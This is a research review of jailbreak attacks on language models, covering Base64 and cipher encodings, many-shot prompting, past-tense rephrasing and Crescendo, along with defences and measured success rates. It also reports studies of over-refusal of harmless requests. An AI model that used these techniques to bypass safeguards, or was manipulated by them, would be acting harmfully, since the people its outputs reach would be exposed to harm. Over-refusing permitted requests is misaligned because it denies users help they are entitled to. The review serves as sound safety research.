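Zhang and colleagues also followed Tülu 3 through three stages of post-training, which its developers have published. The harm gap rose from 55 to 80 points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points under the encoding. The researchers stress that the distance between the two did not shrink. Still, the parallel rise is fairly good news for generalization, since encoded requests improved about as much as plain text. The result covers only one family of models and one encoding.

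Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform the input and found only one that, as a control, sent harmless content through its own transformations and reported how often models wrongly treated it as unsafe. Automatic judges can also be wrong about whether a jailbreak succeeded. Zhang and colleagues' own judge labeled 61% to 70% of responses to harmless plain-text requests as successful jailbreaks, although those requests contained no jailbreak.

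### What was new in 2023

The models had learned to read Base64 from the web, where it is common, and the topics of the harmful requests are common there too. Their safety training probably did not include refusals of Base64 requests, though this is an inference, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has released its safety examples.

The dates are reasonably good evidence that the models had not been trained against these attacks. Wei and colleagues ran their tests before publishing, and told both companies about their findings before submitting the paper. They cite an earlier post about jailbreaking GPT-4 in Morse code. That post can't be older than GPT-4, but the companies might have seen it and updated their models before the tests, though this matters little because the attacks still worked.

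By 2026 researchers could run a fairer test, using newly invented ciphers that appeared in no pretraining text. Earlier work on older models had concluded that such ciphers could not work as jailbreaks because the models could not use them. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, found that some newer models could, and that with their reasoning switched off they answered harmful requests in the cipher. One model from Anthropic and one from Google complied in all five attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complied in one. Older and smaller models produced gibberish, as GPT-3.5 Turbo had in 2023. Five successes in five attempts show only that the true rate is probably above 55%, so these results cannot rank the models, but they do show that some models could use an unfamiliar code without reliably refusing harmful requests in it.

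*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a similar result on a broader set of models. Obfuscation, which includes encoding, drew some harmful answers from all seven models tested, including four that gave none when asked directly. The comparison between models was less reliable because it depended on the judge. Under a judge that followed fixed rules, the success rate of attacks was 40.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 16.8% for its predecessor. Under a judge that assessed the content, the rates were 18.4% and 17.2%.

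### What reasoning changes

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to decode an encoded request. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company used these steps in training its o-series models. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, without safety data. It then generated responses with the relevant safety policy in the prompt, and fine-tuned the model on those responses with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it would learn to recall the policy unaided. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward good use of the policy, as scored by a second model that had access to it.

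In OpenAI's published example, o1 receives a request in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by thirteen places and that GPT-4 mostly misread in 2023. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request, notes that the encoding looks like a trick and consults the policy, and then it refuses. This resembles the 2023 transcript in which GPT-4 decoded a request and then refused, except that o1 decodes the request in its reasoning, where the user cannot forbid it. OpenAI reports strong generalization to unfamiliar safety situations but gives no success rate for encoded requests in the announcement.

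Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* that a model trained on short refusals often has the knowledge it needs but fails to use it. If so, reasoning might help where refusal examples don't. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B base model to refuse plainly worded harmful requests, then tested it on four unfamiliar attacks, including one based on ciphers. The model's internal representations clearly separated plain harmful requests from helpful ones, but mixed the attacks in with the helpful requests. When the researchers took the best of 128 responses instead of the most probable one, the attacks' success rates fell by 60% on average, and the cipher attack's rate fell below 10%.

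They conclude that the model could refuse all along, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. If the selection picks a refusal whenever there is one, a model that refuses only 2% of the time would end up with a refusal 92% of the time when given 128 attempts. More usefully, they found that training the same kind of model to reason about each request, following written guidelines, substantially improved its resistance to the unfamiliar attacks.

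*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) finds that whether a model will refuse is largely settled at the start of its reasoning, and that the rest of the reasoning often has little influence. The paper did not test jailbreaks directly. Encoded requests may be an exception, because a model can hardly decide to refuse a request before decoding it.

Rivasseau's results support that exception. With reasoning switched on, the models decoded the request into English first, and the cipher alone was no longer enough to get a harmful answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, returns an error if a user tries to turn reasoning off, and Rivasseau expects models with this restriction to be mostly safe from the attack. But he did not test Fable 5, and if refusal depends on decoding the request into English, a model that could reason well in the cipher itself might not refuse.

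### Whether jailbroken models keep their abilities

Wei and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers they got were accurate. If a jailbreak makes a model much worse at its task, it is less dangerous than its success rate suggests. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this loss of performance for 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, on five Claude models. They asked harmless biology questions through each jailbreak and compared the scores with those for the same questions asked plainly. To avoid understating what an attacker could get, they tried ten ways of prompting for the answer and kept the best.

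Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its maximum reasoning setting. Much of the difference comes from decoding ability, since the larger Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Models lost more on questions that needed more reasoning, with an average loss of 21.8% on a test of graduate-level science and 12.0% on a test that relied mostly on recall. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost 40% on a longer task in which it worked as an agent.

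When Haiku 4.5 fails to give a harmful answer to an encoded request, it may have misread the request. The same failure from Opus 4.6 is more likely to be a refusal, because that model can usually do the task when it is encoded. Limited ability, which made GPT-3.5 Turbo look safe, therefore explains fewer failures as models improve, though it still matters for long tasks. A model also does not become easy to misuse in practice just because it keeps its abilities under a jailbreak, since most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past the filters Anthropic now runs alongside its models.

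## Many-shot prompting

Unlike encoding, many-shot prompting leaves the request in plain English. It puts invented exchanges, called shots, before the request, and in each one an assistant complies with a harmful request. With enough shots, a model that would otherwise refuse the final request continues the pattern and answers it.

The attack relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, if a prompt lists English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next English word. In many-shot prompting, the model learns from the examples to act as an assistant that never refuses.

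The examples have to fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. In their announcement, Anil and colleagues wrote that the typical window at the start of 2023 was about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models could take a million. The researchers' longest prompts for harmful requests contained about 205 shots in nearly 70,000 tokens, or roughly 340 tokens per shot. A window of 4,000 tokens would have held about a dozen such shots, too few to have much effect. The basic form of the attack also needs the interface that developers use, because the ChatGPT and Claude websites don't let users insert an invented conversation history.

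### From five shots to 256

Anil and colleagues attacked Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B using exchanges invented by a model without safety training. They tested the models with requests that break developers' usage policies, yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and harmless questions that a jailbroken model would answer with insults.

The table gives the share of policy-breaking requests that Claude 2.0 answered, with one prompt per request at each length. A classifier built on Claude 2.0 identified refusals and agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test cases.

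| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The researchers' summary is that the attack on Claude 2.0 doesn't work at all with 5 shots and works consistently with 256, but its success rate varied widely by type of content. Insults appeared in over half of responses after about 8 shots and in over 90% after 256, whereas 205 shots produced violent or hateful material for only 39% of requests.

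On the personality questions, about 128 shots were enough to make all five models give the harmful answer almost every time. This is the main evidence that other developers' models share the weakness of Anthropic's, but the harm is mild, because a model that answers yes to a question about manipulating people has not explained how to do it. The success rates for dangerous requests are for Claude 2.0 alone.

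A separate part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. With 128 shots, it succeeded on 31% of requests to Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack in the benchmark. When the invented requests also used wording from other jailbreaks, the rate rose to about 40%.

The examples had to be varied but didn't have to match the topic of the final request. Examples about discrimination alone failed to obtain deceptive material, while a mix of examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. An attacker therefore doesn't need to already have the kind of information they want from the model.

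### The power law

A success rate of zero at 5 shots could mean that the attack has no effect or that its effect is still too small to see. To tell these apart, the researchers measured the probability that the model assigns to a harmful answer, which can rise a thousandfold before the answer ever appears in a sample. They found that

expected negative log-probability = C × n^(−α) + K.

The left-hand side is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of a given harmful answer, averaged over many requests. It is zero when the model is certain to give the answer, and it grows as the answer becomes less likely. The number of shots is n. C sets the starting point, since with one shot the formula gives C + K. The exponent α sets how quickly further shots help the attacker. K is a floor that the value approaches as n grows but never reaches.

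Suppose C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0. With one shot the value is 10, and the probability of the harmful answer is e^(−10), or about 0.005%. With 16 shots the value is 10/4 = 2.5 and the probability is 8%. With 256 shots the value is 10/16 = 0.625 and the probability is 54%. The next table compares this case with two improvements in the model's safety, one that doubles C and one that halves α.

| Shots | C = 10, α = 0.5 | C = 20, α = 0.5 | C = 10, α = 0.25 |
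|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.0000002% | 0.005% |
| 16 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 256 | 54% | 29% | 8% |
| 1,024 | 73% | 54% | 17% |

Doubling C makes the model look far safer at one shot, but the attacker gets the old result back by using four times as many shots. With K = 0, the number of shots needed to bring the value down to some level L is

n = (C/L)^(1/α),

so multiplying C by any factor multiplies n by that factor raised to the power 1/α. Halving α does nothing at one shot, but the attacker then needs 65,536 shots to reach 54%. Raising K helps in a different way. With K = 3, the probability could never exceed e^(−3), about 5%.

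A context window of a million tokens holds 250 times as much as one of 4,000. With α = 0.5, that growth is enough to cancel an increase in C of about sixteenfold.

These invented probabilities suit a very short answer, such as "yes". The measured values for policy-breaking requests run to several hundred, because any exact paragraph is very unlikely, even when the model is sure to comply in some wording. The law therefore describes a trend and can't be converted into an attack success rate. It also doesn't apply with zero shots, where the formula gives infinity. A modified law, in which the value levels off at small n, fitted some of the researchers' data better.

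### What safety training did to the law

Anil and colleagues tracked the power law while a model went through ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Training changed the starting point but not the exponent. The paper describes this change inconsistently, since the main text says that training increases the "intercept" and a figure caption says that training decreases it. In both passages, though, the harmful answer became less likely at the starting point. Its negative log-probability therefore rose, which means that C in the formula went up.

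The researchers then trained directly against the attack. For supervised fine-tuning, they built prompts of one to ten shots, mixing harmful and harmless examples and requests, and always paired them with a harmless final answer. For reinforcement learning, they replaced the usual safety prompts with many-shot prompts of up to ten shots. They tested the resulting models on prompts of up to 30 shots. Again the starting point rose and the exponent stayed about the same, so the training only increased the number of shots the attack needed. By the formula, if training had doubled C in the example, the number of shots needed for a 54% success rate would grow from 256 to 1,024. At 340 tokens each, that is about 350,000 tokens, which fits easily in a million-token context window.

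Combining many-shot prompting with another jailbreak can reduce the number of examples it needs. In tests, adding a phrase of agreement to the start of every answer in the prompt made the attack succeed more often at all prompt lengths.

This training experiment is a cleaner test of extrapolation than most attacks on commercial models, because the researchers knew what the model had seen in training. The refusals extended from ten shots to 30, in that harmful answers became less likely at every length tested, but adding more shots still worked.

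### A new length and an old mechanism

By publication date, many-shot prompting is newer than the training of all five models, so their compliance is evidence that refusal did not extend to very long prompts. It is less clear that the prompts were unfamiliar in any other way. The short version had been public since 2023. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, put a handful of harmful exchanges before a request and reported success on 81% of AdvBench requests with the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4. (This is a different group from the one that tested encoded requests.)

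Ordinary safety training stopped the short attack on Claude 2.0 but apparently not on that version of GPT-4. This does not fit well with the argument that the long attack is new because ordinary safety training already stops the short one. For some models, then, the long attack may have been a stronger form of an attack that already worked.

Wei, Wang and colleagues also offer a theory of why a few examples might be enough. They treat a model as a mixture of a harmful speaker, with a small weight λ, and a safe speaker. Each harmful example in the prompt is much better explained by the harmful speaker, so it shifts weight towards that speaker. The number of examples that suffices is

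k ≥ (1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)),

where Δ measures how sharply one example distinguishes the two speakers and ε is how close the attacker wants to get to fully harmful behaviour. If λ is one in a million, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, then 17 examples suffice. Safety training that made λ a thousand times smaller would add only seven more. The same formula with λ replaced by 1 − λ gives the number of safe examples needed to push the model the other way, which is three.

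The theory explains why a model that looks very safe may need surprisingly few examples to turn harmful, but it doesn't match the later measurements. In the theory, each early example lowers the negative log-probability by the same amount, but in the measured law each example lowers it by less than the one before. The theory also makes the strong simplifying assumption that each speaker's answers don't depend on the earlier conversation.

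Many-shot prompting is a case of mismatched generalization, like encoding attacks, if long prompts defeat refusals because safety training contained none. It is a case of competition if in-context learning overcomes a tendency to refuse that is still present, and then adding more refusals to the training data may never be enough.

Most of the evidence from Anil and colleagues points to competition. Six tasks unrelated to safety, such as trivia and logic questions, also followed power laws, so the attack seems to improve with more examples just as ordinary learning from a prompt does. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so they learned faster in context and needed fewer shots. A model that refuses at five shots and complies at 200 plainly has a refusal that the extra examples overcome. The researchers also analysed a simplified model in which one component averages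 information over all the examples. As the number of examples n grows, the average settles and the probability of success approaches its limit at a rate of 1/n, which is a power law. They did not check whether real models work this way. But if the same mechanism drives both the attack and ordinary learning, disabling it would damage an ability that users want.

One of their results suggests that unfamiliarity also matters. Swapping the labels that mark the user's and the assistant's turns, translating them, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer" changed the starting point but hardly affected the exponent, and if anything made the attack work better. The researchers suggest this happened because these formats were further from the safety training examples.

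### What in the long prompt does the damage

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, question whether the harmful examples matter at all. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different material and sent 50 clearly harmful requests to open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families, repeating each test with the examples in five random orders. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. A single repeated exchange and meaningless filler text also worked about as well. When the researchers held length constant and varied the number of examples, they found that length mattered more than the number. The success rate peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again near the limit of the context window.

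If filler text works, the model can't be learning from examples of an assistant complying. Its refusals would instead be weaker in long prompts, which is closer to mismatched generalization than to competing objectives. However, nearly all of these prompts also opened with a malicious instruction. When the instruction was harmless, the models mostly resisted, though attacks succeeded somewhat more often near the maximum length. The experiments therefore show that length weakens a model's resistance to another jailbreak, but they are much weaker evidence that length alone is enough.

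The difference from the earlier paper may also come from patching. According to Kim and colleagues, Meta reported using supervised fine-tuning to improve Llama 3.1's resistance to many-shot prompting. Kim and colleagues compared the tuned 8B model with its base version, which had only been pretrained. The base version behaved as the original theory predicts, since harmful examples made it more vulnerable and harmless ones did not. The tuned version resisted harmful examples better and harmless ones worse. Meta's training may have taught the model to resist the published attack, with its long lists of harmful answers, without making refusals more robust in long prompts generally. But instruction tuning changes much more than safety, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the patch.

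The two papers also differ on whether varying the topics of the examples helps the attack. Kim and colleagues found no consistent benefit. They suggest that their examples, taken from public datasets, may have been less novel to the models than examples newly written by a model without safety training.

### Defences

The simplest defences change the prompt before the model receives it. Anil and colleagues tried two of them on 205-shot prompts. Putting 20 examples of refusals before the prompt, an idea from Wei, Wang and colleagues, reduced the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. Adding short warnings before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. They left the effect on harmless uses for future work, so the warnings can't yet count as a complete solution.

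In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) again tried fine-tuning as a defense. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, which combined many-shot attacks that end in an appropriate answer with ordinary conversations and number puzzles that require in-context learning. They also tested a filter that removes the special markers for user and assistant turns from user input, so that an attacker has to improvise substitutes.

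Two other models judged the responses to 48-shot attacks. On the main set of harmful questions, they rated about 45% of the original model's responses inappropriate, compared with 2% of the fine-tuned model's. On prompts designed to provoke insults, the share fell from about 97% to 2%. The filter alone stopped the harmful answers but left more than half of the insults. Fine-tuning also reduced over-refusal and left the model's score on an in-context learning task unchanged. However, when the judges compared replies in ordinary long conversations side by side, they preferred the original model's about 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 20%.

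Fine-tuning flattened the law's slope and often removed it, which Anil and colleagues had not managed to do. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to the examples with improvised markers in their training data, and say the model did not generalize beyond its training set without them. Another possible explanation is the number of shots. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks of 8 to 49 shots for harmful questions, and up to 65 for insults, and tested on no more than 48. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten shots and tested on up to 30. Only the earlier study tested on more shots than it trained on, so the two results may not conflict.

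Ackerman and Panickssery treat the model's window as 8,192 tokens, but Kim and colleagues ran models of the same family at 128,000, so longer tests were possible. On the main set of harmful questions, the slope became gentler but did not disappear, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that harmful answers would return at about 256 shots. They also acknowledge that such a small model may resist the improvised markers partly because it can't make sense of them. Larger models can make sense of such markers. Anil and colleagues replaced the markers with words such as "banana" and "orange", and found that within a few shots the model's internal representation of each word came to resemble that of the speaker it stood for.

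*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding one fixed harmful question and its refusal after the user's request. On Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the attack success rate on HarmBench from 63.5% to 4.2%. Putting the same example at the start of the prompt left the rate at 58%, and putting it in the middle left it at 42.5%. The effect of position would explain why 20 refusals at the start protected Claude 2.0 much less than a warning that also came at the end. Over-refusal on Llama 3.1 barely changed, rising from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another.

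The defence came from an account of how the attack works. Chen and colleagues examined the model's internal activity on the same harmful request after different numbers of shots. After one shot, it resembled the activity for other harmful requests. After 16, it resembled the activity for harmless ones, and the activity for intermediate numbers of shots fell in order between the two. They interpret this as temporary fine-tuning, in which each example shifts the model as a training step on that example would. This fits competition better than unfamiliarity, since the shift builds up with each example. But the derivation holds only to a first approximation, and it treats the total shift as the sum of a harmful part and a safe part, which would make their order irrelevant, although order had a very large effect in the experiment.

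| Defence | Model | Shots | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 refusals before the prompt | Claude 2.0 | 205 | 61% | 54% |
| Warnings before and after the prompt | Claude 2.0 | 205 | 61% | 2% |
| Removing turn markers | Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 45% | 1% |
| Fine-tuning on the attack | Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 45% | 2% |
| One refusal after the request | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 or 64 | 63.5% | 4.2% |
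| One refusal after the request | GPT-4o | 32 | 10.2% | 4.5% |

The rows come from tests that used different requests and judges, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The shot count in the fifth row is uncertain because Chen and colleagues give 63.5% both as the result at 32 shots and as the peak, which they place at 64 shots.

### Newer models

The most recent many-shot figures cover models from 2024 and 2025, and are high for small open models but low for larger ones. Without any added defence, Chen and colleagues obtained harmful answers to 63.5% of HarmBench requests from Llama 3.1 8B and 39.5% from Qwen2.5 7B, but only 10.2% from GPT-4o and 10.5% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256 shots, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 10.7% and DeepSeek-V3 12.1%. Success on these two models still rose as prompts got longer.

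The larger models' low rates are weak evidence that refusal now extends to unfamiliar long prompts. Anthropic had briefed other developers before April 2024, and all of these models came out after that, so their developers could have trained against the attack, added a filter, or both. GPT-4o's results on other attacks look more like the effect of patching than of general improvement. Crescendo succeeded on 46% of the same HarmBench requests, and another attack that unfolds over several turns succeeded on 89%. Like many-shot prompting, both build up a context that makes compliance seem natural, but neither uses a long list of invented answers.

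*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports much stronger resistance to jailbreaks in Anthropic's later models. Across a range of jailbreaks, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 0.07% of the time, while some other developers' models became far less safe under attack. The benchmark doesn't measure many-shot prompting separately, so it can't show whether Anthropic reduced the exponent or only raised the starting point beyond the lengths anyone has tried.

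## Rephrasing requests in the past tense

In July 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion published an attack that only changes the tense of a request. The user asks how people used to do something harmful instead of how to do it. Models that refused the original request often answered this version. The question is in plain English and about as long as the original, whereas many-shot prompting, published three months earlier, needs tens of thousands of tokens of invented conversation.

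### A hundred requests, twenty rewordings each

The researchers used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that covers ten kinds of misuse, such as fraud, malware and physical harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given a short instruction and a few examples, rewrote each request 20 times as a question about the past. A request counted as a success if at least one of its 20 versions drew a harmful answer.

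Two models and a fixed rule judged the answers. GPT-4 rated each one from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a jailbreak. Llama-3 70B labelled answers safe or unsafe and was instructed to require specific harmful details. The table gives GPT-4's verdicts. The other two judges also recorded large increases, though usually smaller ones.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense, up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
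| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% |

R2D2's developers had trained it to resist optimized suffixes, which are strings of characters that a program finds by trial and error. That training did not obviously help it resist requests rephrased in the past tense.

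Llama-3 8B looks the most robust, but the researchers gave it a system prompt (a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's message) telling it to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. The GPT models' system prompt said only that they were helpful assistants. Meta originally wrote the longer prompt for Llama 2, and *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measured its effect on that model using 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them with the system prompt and 14% without it. On the 25 questions about historical events, the rates were 32% and 4%. Some of Llama-3's resistance to past-tense requests may therefore be a reluctance to discuss unpleasant history at all.

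### The twelve requests that never worked

GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 57 of the 100 requests on the first attempt and to 88 within twenty attempts. If the requests were all equally hard, practically all of them would have succeeded by then, so some must be much harder than others. The two figures also limit how likely the hard ones can be to succeed on any one attempt.

Let pᵢ be the chance that request i succeeds at a single attempt. If the measured rates are exact, then

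sum of (1 − pᵢ) = 43, and sum of (1 − pᵢ)^20 = 12.

Each term in the second sum is the matching term in the first multiplied by (1 − pᵢ)^19. The weighted average of those multipliers is 12/43, or about 0.28, so at least one request has a multiplier at least that large, which means its chance of success is at most about 6.5% per attempt.

If the hard requests had a 10% chance of success per attempt, they would not explain the twelve failures. About one in eight such requests would fail all twenty attempts, so nearly all 100 requests would have to be that hard to leave twelve failures, and the success rate on the first attempt would be near 10%. If the hard requests had a 1% chance per attempt, fifteen of them would be enough.

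GPT-4o did not necessarily refuse the hard requests. Some requests in the benchmark ask the model to write something, and putting them in the past tense changes what the user is asking for. In one of the researchers' examples, a request for a social media post that encourages dangerous behaviour becomes a question about how people encouraged such behaviour. The answer to that question doesn't contain the post, but GPT-4 judged answers against the original request.

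### The future tense as a control

Putting a request in the past tense also turns an instruction into a question and removes any sign that the user intends to act. To separate these effects from the effect of the past tense, Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the attack with questions about the future. The future-tense questions were less effective, so turning a request into a question can't be the whole explanation.

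The researchers suggest two reasons for the difference. The examples that developers use to teach refusal may include fewer harmful requests about the past than about the future or hypothetical events. Alternatively, models may treat questions about history as more benign than questions about what somebody might do, which is often correct.

### Adding the missing refusals

If past-tense requests get through because the safety training data lacks examples of refusing them, adding such examples should stop the attack. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a few hundred past-tense refusals, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but the model also refused 22% of harmless requests. With a smaller share of refusals in the training data, it refused only 6% of harmless requests, but the attack still succeeded 24% of the time.

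This result is the researchers' main evidence that the attack is a case of mismatched generalization. The contrast with many-shot prompting supports their view, since a small amount of training stopped the past-tense attack completely, whereas Anthropic's training against many-shot prompting only raised the number of examples an attacker needed.

GPT-3.5 Turbo may have learned that a harmful request stays harmful in the past tense, or it may have become more likely to refuse anything that sounds risky. The rise in over-refusal suggests at least some of the second. Testing the model on harmless historical questions about dangerous subjects, like those in *XSTest*, would help distinguish the two. A model that had learned the first would refuse a past-tense request for a weapon's design but still explain why a war began.

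### An extrapolation test in a familiar language

Models easily understood these questions because the past tense is common in pretraining text. This avoids a problem with encoded requests, where a weak model can look safe because it can't decode them. It also makes the attack new only in a limited sense, since the requests and the grammar were already familiar and only refusals of past-tense requests were missing from training.

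A past-tense question about a harmful method resembles two kinds of training example that call for opposite responses. It shares its subject with harmful requests, which the model has learned to refuse, and its form with questions about history, which the model has almost certainly learned to answer. In 2024, the question's form often influenced the response more than its subject did. The model's difficulty may therefore be in interpolating between the two kinds of example. If so, the experiment is better evidence of how models separate harmful requests from harmless ones than of how they handle inputs unlike anything in their training.

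Andriushchenko and Flammarion hypothesize that the result comes from the model's internal representations, the patterns of activity that encode a text's meaning. They cite work suggesting that models trained mostly on English map other languages onto similar representations, which would explain why refusals carry over from English to other languages. The past and present tenses mean different things, so a model must represent them differently, and a refusal attached to the representation of one need not apply to the other.

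### When answering is the right response

Answering a past-tense request is not always a failure of safety training. People such as historians, novelists and fraud investigators have good reasons to ask how past crimes were committed, and a model that refused would be much less useful to them. Before the attack was public, Röttger and colleagues had already listed historical events among their ten kinds of safe prompt in 2023, and GPT-4 answered all 25 questions of that kind. But those questions ask what happened or why, and seldom how to do anything.

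The best evidence for this reading comes from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether o1-mini and o1-preview resist attacks better when they reason for longer. On tasks with clear rules, such as doing arithmetic while ignoring a planted instruction to give a wrong answer, the success rate of most attacks fell towards zero as reasoning time grew. They also combined many-shot prompting with harmful requests in the present and the past tense. The success rate stayed below 5% in the present tense but reached 25% in the past tense, and longer reasoning did not seem to help.

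After reading the answers, Zaremba and colleagues concluded that the past-tense task was ambiguous. In their published example, the model is asked how people used to plagiarize academic work without getting caught. It describes copying without attribution and rewording without citation, and notes that modern software makes both harder to get away with. The automatic grader marked this as assistance with wrongdoing, but the researchers found nothing illegal in it. A university might publish similar text to help its staff recognize plagiarism.

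The researchers reached a similar conclusion from a second experiment. An automated attacker that could freely rephrase each harmful request succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Early on, it usually removed any sign of bad intent. The researchers attribute the attacker's success to a mismatch between the grader, which compared each answer with the original harmful request, and OpenAI's policies, which may allow an answer to the rephrased one.

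Andriushchenko and Flammarion found something similar when they added o1-mini and o1-preview to a later version of their paper. They cautioned that many of the answers would be of little use to an attacker. A vague account of how fraudsters operated adds as much to the attack success rate as a usable plan for fraud if the judge marks both as harmful.

This evidence is inconclusive, because plagiarism is among the mildest subjects in these benchmarks and OpenAI's researchers were assessing their own company's models. Longer reasoning didn't help, but the models may still have been making a mistake. If training had taught a model that anything phrased as history is acceptable, it would reach the same conclusion however long it reasoned. An accurate account of how people used a method that still works also gives a reader almost everything that direct instructions would.

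GPT-4o's results also fit badly with a deliberate policy. If OpenAI had decided which historical questions its model should answer, different wordings of the same question should mostly get the same treatment. But 31 of the 100 requests failed at the first attempt and succeeded at a later one, when only the wording and the randomness in the model's reply had changed. Some of those early failures may have been answers too mild for a rating of 10. The rest suggest that the model is inconsistent about which requests it refuses. The overall success rate is therefore probably a mixture of acceptable answers, mistakes and inconsistency, in proportions that can't be determined from the published numbers.

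### The precursor in Crescendo

In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) compare Crescendo's gradual approach to the sales technique of getting a small agreement before asking for a larger one. In one of their conversations, Google's Gemini Ultra refuses a direct request for instructions for an improvised incendiary weapon. The user then asks about the history of homemade weapons in a civil war and about the first weapon on the model's list, and the model answers when the user finally asks, "How was it created back then?"

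Andriushchenko and Flammarion point to this conversation and argue that its last step is often enough alone. Russinovich and colleagues, who invented Crescendo, attribute its success to the gradual build-up, which they say works because models tend to follow patterns and give weight to recent text, especially text they wrote themselves. If Andriushchenko and Flammarion are right, some of that success may have come from tense instead. But many of the tasks Russinovich and colleagues used, such as writing a manifesto or an article denying climate change, have no obvious historical version.

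A developer who read about Crescendo would probably have collected long conversations that escalate and trained the model to notice the escalation. Nothing in the paper would have prompted them to add single questions in the past tense. So although Crescendo made this ingredient public, training against Crescendo would probably not have covered the new attack.

### Ordinary rewordings

Past-tense questions are designed to get past refusals, even though they look innocent. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) tested whether refusals extend to rewordings that weren't designed to evade them. They had GPT-4o paraphrase each of the same 100 JailbreakBench requests about 1,000 times, without instructing it to evade refusals.

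They also produced a second set of about 1,000 questions per request, worded less like the original. A model without safety training answered each request, and GPT-4o then wrote questions that would lead to those answers, so the new questions included details from the harmful answers. GPT-4o did not refuse to write them, which the researchers take as a sign that learning to refuse harmful questions doesn't teach a model to avoid producing them.

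The table gives the share of requests with at least one success and the average number of successes per request.

| Model | Original, 100 attempts | Paraphrases: any success | Paraphrases: average successes | Questions from answers: any success | Questions from answers: average successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 67% | 22 | 89% | 36 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 2% | 53% | 15 | 91% | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3% | 68% | 25 | 89% | 45 |
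| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40% | 92% | 264 | 99% | 123 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 50% | 88% | 182 | 96% | 71 |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 91% | 357 | 97% | 95 |

Addepalli and colleagues conclude that safety training is brittle even against natural prompts, which is true when an attacker can try a thousand wordings. But on average, only about 2% of paraphrases and under 4% of the questions derived from answers worked on GPT-4o. A past-tense question worked on the same model at the first attempt for 57% of the same requests. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but the judges alone can't explain a difference of about 25 times. GPT-4o's refusals extended to nearly all ordinary rewordings, and the past tense was an unusually weak spot.

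The first column also serves as a control for the past-tense study. On GPT-4o, even 100 attempts at the original wording succeeded for only 3% of requests, so repetition does not explain the jump to 88% with past-tense wording. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same control gives 40%, so repetition might account for some of the 74% in the past-tense study, although the control used an older snapshot of the model.

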